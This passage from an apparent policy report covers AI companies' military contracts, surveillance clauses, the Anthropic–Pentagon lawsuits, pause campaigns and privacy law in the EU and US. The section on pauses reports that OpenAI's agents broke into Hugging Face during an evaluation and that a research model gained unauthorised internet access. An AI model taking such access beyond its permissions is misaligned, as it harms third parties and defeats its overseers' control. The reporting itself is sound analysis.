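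| Wording | What it forbids | What it may still allow |
|---|---|---|
| "Consistent with applicable laws" | Surveillance that breaks the law | Surveillance that the law permits, on a narrow reading |
| "Intentionally", "deliberate" | Using the system to watch Americans on purpose | Collecting Americans' data while watching foreigners |
| "U.S. persons and nationals" | Surveillance of citizens and permanent residents | Surveillance of foreign students, visitors and many other migrants |
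| "Commercially acquired" | Using bought data to track Americans | Buying the data and analysing it for other purposes |

A court could read "consistent with applicable laws" broadly, as the contract's reason for banning domestic surveillance, or narrowly, as limiting the ban to what those laws already prohibit. On the narrow reading, the sentence adds nothing to "all lawful purposes". The second sentence favours the broad reading. It bans tracking people with purchased data, and because agencies can often buy Americans' data legally, that ban would be pointless if it only repeated the law. A government lawyer could still argue that the second sentence only explains the first and has the same limits.

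The word "intentionally" is a bigger weakness. Section 702, the American law on collecting foreigners' messages, also forbids agencies from intentionally targeting Americans, yet they collect a lot of Americans' messages under it. The word suits surveillance of a named person better than mass surveillance, which starts without a named target. An analyst who asked the system to find suspicious patterns in a whole city's location records could argue that he was not deliberately tracking any American, at least until the system picked one out.

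OpenAI also reported that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. This promise may protect Americans more than the two published sentences do, but it does not appear in them. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the exclusion covered the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is believed to have bought commercial data on Americans. The Intercept (2026) argued that OpenAI's confused explanations that week had raised further doubts about what it would do for the government.

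The amendment did not change the terms on weapons, which bar OpenAI's system from directing autonomous weapons on its own where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to those policies as they stood at signing. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI replied that the published wording does not do this, and that the Pentagon can change its policies whenever it wants. OpenAI also limits its models to the cloud, which it says rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on board.

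Mulligan reasonably argued that OpenAI's deal was stronger than Anthropic's old one. OpenAI runs its own filters on the system and has engineers with security clearance involved, so it has some chance of noticing a breach, while Anthropic relied on a promise it could not check. The public has no way to notice a breach. OpenAI said that government rules prevented it from publishing the whole contract. In July, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, complained that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about the guardrails in its AI contracts.

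On the four-grade scale, the amendment is a condition, but a fragile one. An American who suspected the Pentagon of using the system to track her could not enforce the agreement, because she is not a party to it. OpenAI could terminate it if the Pentagon broke it. According to TechRadar, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the new wording dealt with the gaps, but even he told people not to rely on trust in AI companies or intelligence agencies.

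### Two laws and two opposite rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. One lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier if an "adversary" might use the supplier's products to sabotage or subvert a military system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges under the 2018 law.

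Anthropic won the California case on the first law. Lin temporarily blocked the designation on 26 March and struck it down on 27 August. She found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them, which the First Amendment forbids, and had denied it a fair chance to respond before they acted.

Lin relied heavily on the government's own conduct. Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security days before calling it a danger. Michael had kept negotiating after the formal decision, and officials were still discussing how to use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. *Judge* (Huamani, 2026) reports that government lawyers at a July hearing called AI models too "enormous and opaque" to inspect like hardware. But the lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals.

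The D.C. Circuit was more deferential to the Pentagon. On 8 April it refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a war. On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon, two to one.

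According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, so it could withhold functions that the military wanted. The law does not require a bad motive, and the majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble. They also rejected the retaliation claim, because they thought the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term rather than for its opinions. Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion from largely the same events.

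Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop deception and sabotage, not a contractor's honest enforcement of its terms, and warned that any company replacing Anthropic would face the same threat. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar criticism. If OpenAI tried to enforce the surveillance clause in its amendment against the Pentagon's wishes, officials could threaten it with the label they used on Anthropic.

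On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it. Employees of OpenAI and Google had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. By then, their employers were competing for the work Anthropic had lost.

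### Other suppliers step in

Even a complete victory in court would not give Anthropic its contracts back, because Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Google's terms allow use for "any lawful government purpose", according to a Reuters report carried by Hiru News. By June the Pentagon had moved about two-thirds of its Anthropic-based systems to competitors, Michael said, according to MeriTalk.

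This is the one-sided penalty from the two-player race model, except that the government imposed it on the company that showed restraint. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton School, told Nolan that the other companies could have united against the Pentagon but let it play them off against one another. If every leading company had insisted on the same two red lines, Hegseth would have had to accept them, use weaker AI or force a company to comply.

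Anthropic still gained customers by refusing to drop its limits, and it kept growing despite the dispute. Its experience shows that a company can keep a limit and withstand the consequences when the public approves. But Anthropic had set these limits before any protest, and public approval did not persuade the Pentagon to accept them.

### Google's staff and Project Maven

In 2018, Google's own employees forced its management to make a similar choice. Google had agreed the year before to help the Pentagon's Project Maven use AI to identify objects in drone footage. When the press revealed the contract, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, saying that Google should not be "in the business of war". About a dozen resigned.

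In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later it published AI principles in which it promised not to build weapons, or surveillance technology that violated internationally accepted norms.

The employees got Google to stop working on Maven, but the Pentagon continued the project with other companies. Palantir later built it into a system worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Conceding was also easier for Google because the original contract was reportedly worth about $9 million and the company needed the goodwill of researchers whom rivals were eager to hire.

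In February 2025, Google removed its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, less than seven years after making it. In explaining the new principles, Demis Hassabis and a colleague cited global competition for leadership in AI. By then Google had also become less tolerant of protest. In 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its contract with the Israeli government. In its 2026 Pentagon deal, Google agreed to let its AI be used for any lawful government purpose.

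No law or contract prevented Google from withdrawing its promise. OpenAI's surveillance clause is harder to withdraw because it is part of an agreement with the Pentagon, but the two parties can change it without asking the public.

### Requests to slow down

Pause campaigners ask AI companies to give up some of their progress, which would be a much bigger sacrifice than the contract change that customers and employees asked OpenAI to make.

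The Future of Life Institute published its open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signers called for a six-month pause at every laboratory and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not stop quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

None of the leading companies paused. Altman said the letter lacked technical detail and that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. Pichai said a pause could not work without governments. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis later signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it committed them to nothing. In July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

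In September 2025 two activists began hunger strikes. Guido Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and demanded that the company stop building more powerful AI. Michaël Trazzi sat outside Google DeepMind in London and asked Hassabis to commit to a pause if the other companies did the same. Amodei does not appear to have answered publicly. Google DeepMind replied that safety was a priority but did not commit to the pause, and Hassabis's later remark at Davos was not a commitment either.

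In February 2026, Anthropic defied the Pentagon by keeping limits on two uses of its AI. That same month, it dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models. Keeping the limits on use lost Anthropic one powerful customer, but pausing alone could have lost it the AI race.

The marchers who visited Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in March asked for a conditional pause, which avoids this problem. No chief executive is known to have promised one in reply. When Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace in September, they asked governments to act, much as Pichai had in 2023. On 9 November, eight weeks after Amodei's appeal, Anthropic announced its next flagship model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

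On 18 November the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", on the grounds that the company warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signers included both safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster. The organisers counted over 1,000 signatures within a week.

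Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time the day after the statement, so the statement could have influenced investors. The company raised about $81 billion, the largest such sale on record, and the shares rose 17% on the first day, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). They briefly fell below the offer price within a week but were well above it by early December. If the statement put off any buyers, the effect was too small to see.

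### Pauses after incidents

OpenAI did pause some of its training in 2026, but this followed a July incident in which its own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) that the two-week pause, announced on 18 August, applied to some of the company's reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward.

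The second pause happened because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Since then it has kept live internet access out of frontier training and built a system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

These are larger changes than any march has obtained, though the 11-day pause was far shorter than the six months requested in 2023. Their purpose was also different, since OpenAI stopped to fix a fault and then resume, and its new controls make training safer without necessarily slowing it.

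The internet access explains OpenAI's September pause better than the protests in London and San Francisco days earlier, because it accounts for both what the company stopped and what it changed afterwards. Public attention may still have affected how much OpenAI disclosed. After the July break-in, METR, an outside evaluator, investigated and published its findings, which made it harder for OpenAI to fix the problem quietly. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the same attack.

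On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The proposal is the closest any company has come to the conditional pause that marchers wanted, because the limits would bind every participant.

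The proposal followed months of protests, the summer's incidents, an election and the California lawsuit, so nobody can say which of them prompted it. Companies would also need to agree on how to measure capability. On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. The proposal remains only a statement until the companies sign something that an outsider can check.

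### Employees who object

OpenAI's employees have forced its leaders to reverse a decision, though not to slow down. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Many of them also stood to lose the money they expected from a planned share sale if the company collapsed. Employees can therefore overrule a board when nearly all of them agree and doing so is also in their own interest.

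Objections about safety usually come from fewer people. In 2024 former OpenAI employees revealed that departing staff had risked losing their shares unless they signed a promise never to criticise the company. Within days of the press reports, OpenAI said it would not enforce those promises. That made it easier for former employees to warn the public, but it did not protect current employees.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

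Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while raising a genuine concern. Outsiders can't judge without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. Even justified dismissals could make the remaining researchers more cautious about talking to evaluators, and outsiders depend on those conversations to learn about incidents like the one in July.

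## What privacy and freedom guarantees campaigns ask for

The surveillance limits in OpenAI's contract apply only to OpenAI and one customer. Civil liberties groups want guarantees that cover every company and agency and that ordinary people can enforce in court. Campaigns to slow AI often object to surveillance too, but few ask for a specific guarantee against it.

### Two sets of demands

A group's policy proposals are a better guide to its demands than speeches at its rallies. PauseAI (2024) and Stop AI have each published a detailed proposal. Irreplaceable, which leads the "Freeze AI Now" coalition, and Pull The Plug set out their aims more briefly in calls to join their autumn 2026 protests. The civil liberties texts in the table are well-known demands from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), EPIC, Amnesty International, the digital rights group Access Now, and European Digital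 Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups.

| Text | Limits on AI development | Privacy and freedom |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI, proposal | Pause above GPT-4's level; treaty; international agency | None |
| Stop AI, proposal | Permanent ban on general-purpose AI | Ban on AI for mass surveillance and censorship; rights to vote, assemble and speak |
| Irreplaceable, walkout call | Freeze | Complaints about lost privacy and surveillance |
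| Pull the Plug, march call | Regulation and democratic oversight | Complaints about surveillance and invasions of privacy |
| ACLU, model law on police surveillance, 2016 | None | Elected councils must approve surveillance technology before police acquire it |
| EPIC and allies, Universal Guidelines for AI, 2018 | Duty to shut down a system that humans can no longer control | Ban on secret profiling; right to a human decision |
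| Access Now, Amnesty, EDRi and others, open letter, 2021 | None | Worldwide ban on biometric recognition that enables mass surveillance |

None of the civil liberties texts mentions a race between AI developers. They all date from before 2023, when the race became a major public issue, so the omission is weak evidence of what the groups think about it now. EPIC's proposed duty to shut down an uncontrollable AI system is the closest to what pause campaigners demand, but it applies to a system that an institution already runs and would not stop a company from training the next one.

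Stop AI asks for freedoms more explicitly than the other three campaigns, but parts of its proposal would severely restrict speech. It wants governments to ban all AI-generated text, images, audio and video and to destroy what already exists. PauseAI would consider limiting the publication of more efficient training methods, using means similar to those governments use against illegal pornography. It also wants to reward whistleblowers, but to detect forbidden training rather than to protect employees.

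The Freeze coalition leaves the content of any safeguards largely to Congress. *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (2026), an invitation to a workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described the walkout's demand as a pause until there is a plan for safety, public oversight and shared benefits. Several British groups that marched together in London in February 2026 asked for binding citizens' assemblies, stronger safeguards and a global pause on frontier research, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026). Pull the Plug could reasonably answer that an assembly should choose the guarantees, but that leaves open what happens if the assembly chooses weak ones.

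Only one prominent text combines limits on AI development with privacy and freedom guarantees in detail. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls for banning superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it. It also calls for people to have the right to see, correct and delete their personal data, including data in training sets and the inferences companies draw from it. A clause on "psychological privacy" would stop AI from exploiting data about users' mental or emotional states.

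PauseAI and Public Citizen, a partner in the Freeze coalition, signed the declaration. The ACLU, EPIC, EDRi, Access Now and Amnesty are not among the listed organisations, but EPIC co-founder Marc Rotenberg and Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, signed as individuals. Some groups work on both sides. Demand Progress Education Fund signed the declaration. It also signed the People's AI Action Plan, a joint statement, alongside EPIC and the digital rights group Fight for the Future, according to the AI Now Institute's list of signers.

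Bernie Sanders has tried in Congress to link slowing AI development with protecting privacy and freedom. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of his bill, quotes the 2023 open letter on pausing AI. In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, Sanders argues that a ban on new data centres would give the country time to protect privacy and democracy. But the ban would not guarantee good privacy rules.

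### Limits on watching and identifying people

A ban on mass surveillance would forbid the government from monitoring a whole population to find suspects. Courts would have to enforce it, probably with help from an inspector who could see classified programmes, because people rarely know that an agency is watching them. An agency can evade the ban by defining surveillance narrowly. For example, it could store everyone's records but say it "collects" a record only when an official reads it. James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, suggested this definition in 2013, when he compared stored data to books in a library.

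The word "mass" also needs a threshold. The Policing Project's *Bulk Data and AI* describes a February 2026 workshop where experts considered ways to measure the intensity of state surveillance. Without such a measure, police could call a very broad search a targeted inquiry.

Biometric identification is easier to define. The strictest demand would ban everyone from identifying people in public by their faces, voices or other bodily traits, while milder versions cover only the police or only live cameras. A data protection authority could enforce any of these bans by inspecting the software and fining its users. Police can get round a ban by tracking people without biometric data. The American company Veritone sells a tool that it says does this, following people across video footage by their clothing, build and accessories.

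Campaigners also want to require agencies to get a warrant before using data acquired commercially, if they would need one to demand the same data directly. Judges would enforce this by examining each request and excluding improperly obtained evidence from trials. An agency might still pay a contractor to analyse the data and report only the conclusions, unless the law covered those as well as the records.

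### Control over data and decisions

Purpose limitation forbids organisations from reusing data for an unrelated purpose, and data minimisation forbids them from collecting more than they need. Europeans can complain about violations to national data protection authorities, which can fine companies and order them to stop. Companies can most easily evade the rules by stating a purpose so broad that almost any use fits, such as "improving our services".

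Campaigns also demand consent rules, which would let people keep their data out of AI training even when a company openly says it will use the data that way. An opt-in rule forbids training without permission, while an opt-out rule forbids it only after someone objects. Regulators could fine offenders or make them delete models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete face recognition models it had developed from users' photos.

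Companies usually prefer opt-outs because few people use them. In May 2025 Meta began training its AI on the public posts of adult European users who had not objected, and a German court declined to stop it. A person who objected could still appear in the training data through a friend's public posts. A strict opt-in rule is the only one of these guarantees likely to slow the training of frontier AI noticeably, since developers would have less data. PauseAI supports a ban on training with copyrighted material partly because it would also slow training.

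Other demands concern decisions about jobs, loans, benefits or prison. People want to know when an AI system has influenced such a decision, to have a human review it and to be able to appeal. Regulators and courts would enforce these rights. An organisation can comply on paper by having an employee approve hundreds of recommendations a day without examining them. In 2023, the EU's highest court closed a related loophole, which would have let a German credit agency say that it only calculated a score and lenders say that a human made the decision. The court ruled that the score could itself count as an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily.

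### Private conversations and dissent

A confidentiality rule for chatbots would forbid companies to disclose conversations or use them for advertising and training without permission. Privacy regulators could enforce these limits, and judges could refuse demands for the conversations, as they do with many letters between lawyers and clients. A company can weaken this protection by keeping logs it says were deleted, or a court may order it to keep them. In May 2025 an American judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including deleted ones, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*. The order remained in force until September.

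Sam Altman has argued that conversations with AI should have protection similar to that of conversations with a doctor or lawyer. Such a privilege would help users, but it would also help OpenAI resist demands for evidence against itself. It could include an exception for lawsuits about the chatbot's conduct, so that a bereaved family could still obtain the conversations that preceded a suicide.

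AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, can also expose other people's messages. Fight for the Future's *AI SNITCHES* gives the example of a user booking a holiday rental with friends, whose agent might read the group's messages to find dates that suit everyone, without the friends' agreement. Encryption protects a message in transit but not from an agent that can read the recipient's screen, so the letter demands that developers put privacy at the core of these products.

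Guarantees for speech and protest would bar the state from using AI to identify or punish people for lawful dissent. Whistleblower laws would bar employers from retaliating against staff who report a danger. To enforce either protection, the victim would normally have to go to court. An employer can evade a whistleblower law by giving another reason for a dismissal, such as a breach of confidentiality. Outsiders often can't check that reason, as with the three researchers OpenAI dismissed.

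### The EU's banned uses

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans some uses of AI outright. Eight bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025. In summary, they forbid:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty to cause such harm
- scoring people on their social behaviour or personality in ways that lead to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
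- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
- building face recognition databases by indiscriminately copying images from the internet or security cameras
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer a person's race, politics, religion, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation
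- live biometric identification by the police in public places, with exceptions

Several of these bans are narrowly worded. For example, police may not predict crime "solely" from a profile, so the ban doesn't cover a system that also uses verified facts about a person's conduct. The rule on police use of live identification doesn't cover shops or stadiums, although general data protection law restricts their use of it.

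A campaign against face recognition shaped this list. In January 2020 the press obtained a draft European Commission paper that considered a temporary ban on the technology in public places, but the published version dropped the idea. In November EDRi and its allies launched Reclaim Your Face, a campaign for a permanent ban on biometric mass surveillance. Its official petition fell far short of the million signatures needed to require a formal response from the Commission. But the campaigners found allies in government, including the EU's data protection authorities, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a complete ban on live biometric identification in public.

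National governments insisted on exceptions for the police, and the Parliament conceded them that December. Amnesty called the result a "devastating global precedent". The final police rule is much closer to the Commission's original 2021 proposal, which already contained a ban with exceptions, than to the version the Parliament had supported. Campaigners can more plausibly take credit for the bans on indiscriminate copying of faces and on inferring emotions at work, because they had demanded both and neither was in the original proposal. On the four-grade scale, they won a condition on police cameras and a halt to some other uses.

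### What police may still do

Police may use live biometric identification for three purposes. The first is to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a real threat of terrorism. The third is to look for suspects in listed serious crimes, such as murder or armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

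A country must first pass its own law allowing these uses. Police must then assess the effect on people's rights and get approval from a court or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency they can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours and delete the results if it is refused. They may search only for particular people, but campaigners regard even a carefully authorised search as mass surveillance because a camera has to scan everyone who passes to find them.

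The ban has two larger gaps. AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes are exempt from the whole Act, even when a private company runs them. Police can also record a crowd and identify people later. The Act classifies such searches as "high-risk" and generally requires approval from a court or other authority.

In March 2025, Hungary's parliament made it easier to ban Pride marches and let police identify participants by face recognition. Attending a banned march was a petty offence, far less serious than the crimes for which the EU AI Act allows live identification. Civil liberties groups argued that the law broke Article 5 of the Act, but that depended partly on whether comparing photographs after a short delay still counted as live. The Act's definition includes short delays, to prevent evasion, but doesn't specify how long they can be.

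### The 2026 changes

The EU revised the AI Act in 2026 to make compliance easier for companies. The Parliament approved the revision in June, according to European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the changes were in force by the end of July. Legislators kept all eight existing bans and added two.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original eight bans |
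| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including police searches of recorded footage (previously August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products (previously August 2027) |

The delay means police will not need approval under the AI Act to run face recognition on recorded footage until December 2027, 16 months later than planned, although national law and data protection rules still apply. The delay also covers AI that employers use to select staff and banks use to judge borrowers.

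The new bans began to apply three days before Pull the Plug's December march (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Legislators acted after an outcry in January over sexualised images of real people that xAI's chatbot Grok had produced. The bans applied less than a year after the outcry, while the campaign against live face recognition took more than four years to win a partial ban. The victims of the images were easy to identify, and no police force wanted to keep the technology.

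### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States signed it that September, but it binds signatories only after they ratify it. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council members.

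The treaty requires governments to protect privacy, equality and democratic processes when public authorities use AI, and to give people an effective way to complain. It does not ban any use of AI, but each government must consider whether to ban or suspend uses it thinks incompatible with human rights. For private companies, governments can apply the treaty's duties directly or choose other measures. During the negotiations, many civil society groups opposed giving governments this choice.

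The same groups objected to the exemption for national security. A government need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, though these must still respect international human rights law. The treaty does not cover national defence, and it covers research and development only if testing could interfere with people's rights. With these exemptions, it would do little about the surveillance that Anthropic refused to support or the training of frontier AI. A conference of member states reviews how the treaty works, but citizens cannot bring complaints to it as they would to a court.

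Europeans have a stronger remedy in the older European Convention on Human Rights. In 2019 Moscow police used face recognition to find Nikolay Glukhin, who had travelled on the metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his privacy and freedom of expression. Russia had left the Council of Europe by then and was ignoring the court's rulings, but the judgment guides courts in its remaining members.

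### How American law compares

The United States has no general privacy law for companies and no national law on face recognition. The Constitution requires a warrant for many searches, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police also need one to demand a week or more of location records from a phone company. Agencies argue that the ruling doesn't apply when they buy similar records. In April 2024, the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 for a bill to close this gap, but the Senate did not pass it. In 2025, Montana became the first state to restrict such purchases by its own authorities.

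State laws can have effects beyond the state when citizens can sue under them. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get written consent before they collect people's biometric data. The ACLU sued Clearview AI, which had copied billions of photographs from the internet, under that law. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop giving most private businesses in the country access to its database. Police outside Illinois could still use it, because the Illinois law does not restrict them.

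| Demand | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on mass surveillance | Courts forbid indiscriminate storage of communications data, with exceptions for serious threats to national security | Some bulk collection banned; collection under Section 702 and abroad continues |
| Limits on biometric identification | Article 5, with police exceptions; data protection law | State and city laws only |
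| Warrant for commercially acquired data | Legal basis required, not always a warrant | No national requirement; Montana restricts purchases |
| Purpose limitation and data minimisation | General right against companies and most public bodies | Federal agencies, with wide exceptions; companies in some states |
| Consent or opt-out for training data | Right to object; consent not always required | No general right |
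| Notice, human review and appeal | Rights against significant decisions made solely by machine | Reasons for refusing credit; wider rules in California from 2027 |
| Confidential chatbot conversations | Data protection law; no special privilege | No special privilege |
| Speech, protest and whistleblowers | Human rights law; protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act | Constitutional protection against government; California protects some AI safety staff |

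Two of these American protections are narrower than they look. California's whistleblower rule, part of SB 53, mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, so an engineer on another team who noticed the same danger might have to rely on general employment law. California's rules on automated decisions apply when software replaces or largely replaces human judgment. An employer can therefore avoid them by giving a manager real authority to overrule the software, which would be a good outcome if the manager used that authority.

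The main difference is that Europeans have a general right over their personal data, and governments must justify exceptions to it, while Americans mostly have separate rights against particular agencies, industries or technologies. But American courts protect speech strongly, and a federal judge relied on that protection when she ruled for Anthropic against the Pentagon. Neither legal system gives people a right to a slower AI race.

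### Objections from police, security agencies and developers

British ministers have defended live face recognition as a way to catch dangerous criminals, and The Canary quotes the policing minister, Sarah Jones, as saying that "law abiding citizens have nothing to fear". Shaun Thompson, a youth worker whom London police had stopped after a false match, challenged the technology's use in court with Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, and they lost. In April, Big Brother Watch's *This facial recognition fight is FAR from over* (2026) asked for donations towards an appeal.

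Police have evidence to support their use of live facial recognition. London's Metropolitan Police reported that in the year to September 2025 its live cameras scanned about three million faces, led to 962 arrests, or roughly one for every 3,000 faces, and produced ten false alerts. The figures do not measure how many of those arrested would have been caught anyway, and eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people.

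Making face recognition more accurate would not answer the objection that police could use it to identify everyone at a demonstration. A motion in the UK Parliament argues that a nationwide system would treat every citizen as a potential suspect and threaten the right to demonstrate, and it mentions recent mass arrests of peaceful demonstrators. Such motions rarely lead to a debate, let alone a law. A ban on face recognition at demonstrations would protect protesters and still let police search for a murderer in a railway station, but police would also scan every other passenger there.

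Security agencies object to a warrant requirement for purchased data because advertisers and foreign governments can buy the same records without one. The Biden administration made a similar argument against the 2024 House bill. This is a better reason to restrict sales to other buyers too than to let agencies buy the data freely, because the government, unlike an advertiser, can arrest people. A panel advising the director of national intelligence warned in a report released in 2023 that such data covers nearly everyone and could facilitate blackmail, stalking and harassment. Investigators also need time and some evidence to obtain a warrant, which could delay them at the start of an inquiry, but an exception for emergencies would deal with the most urgent cases.

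Developers argue that strict consent rules would favour the largest companies over new ones, because the largest can ask billions of existing users for permission while new ones depend on public data. They also point out that privacy can conflict with fairness. A company may need to know applicants' ethnicity to check whether a hiring system discriminates against an ethnic group, but data minimisation discourages collecting that information. European legislators partly accepted this argument. Their 2026 revision widened the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, as Orrick explains.

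Privacy groups can accept that exception if companies use the data only for the test and then delete it. The complaint about large companies is harder to answer because an opt-in rule would probably strengthen firms such as Meta and Google. Regulators could reduce this advantage by forbidding companies to make their other services conditional on consent to AI training.

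## Enforcing limits on AI without mass surveillance

A pause or treaty on AI would achieve little unless someone can check that developers obey it, but the checks could damage the privacy civil liberties groups want to protect. A government looking for secret training runs has reason to ask who owns or rents chips and how they are used. Under a treaty, the United States and China would also want to inspect each other's data centres. The effect on ordinary people depends mainly on what the rules limit. Counting the chips in a large data centre reveals little about anyone, while enforcing a ban on a line of research could mean questioning scientists and scanning what people type into chatbots.

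### The argument for watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (somewhat harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would fail because others would rediscover the method, and a few of the billions of people who could use it would do so.

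To survive such a discovery, states would have to stop almost every individual who tried to build a bomb. Bostrom thinks a general ability to do that would take "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". He expects that even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it if the alternative were the destruction of whole regions.

Bostrom's argument is conditional, and he leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball. Nautilus' *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready* calls his "High-tech Panopticon" dystopian, but he told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He also suggests narrower measures against particular dangers. For example, a few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA, so that nobody else would need to own DNA synthesis machines.

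Some critics of AI controls accept the link between control and surveillance and conclude that the controls would be worse than the risk. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2025 essay that as AI becomes cheaper, stopping its spread will require increasingly draconian measures. They would rather make society more resilient to misuse. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which explores ways to monitor chips, concedes that such monitoring could carry "significant risks to privacy and civil liberties". It cites 2023 criticism by the policy analyst Adam Thierer and the AI researcher Jeremy Howard.

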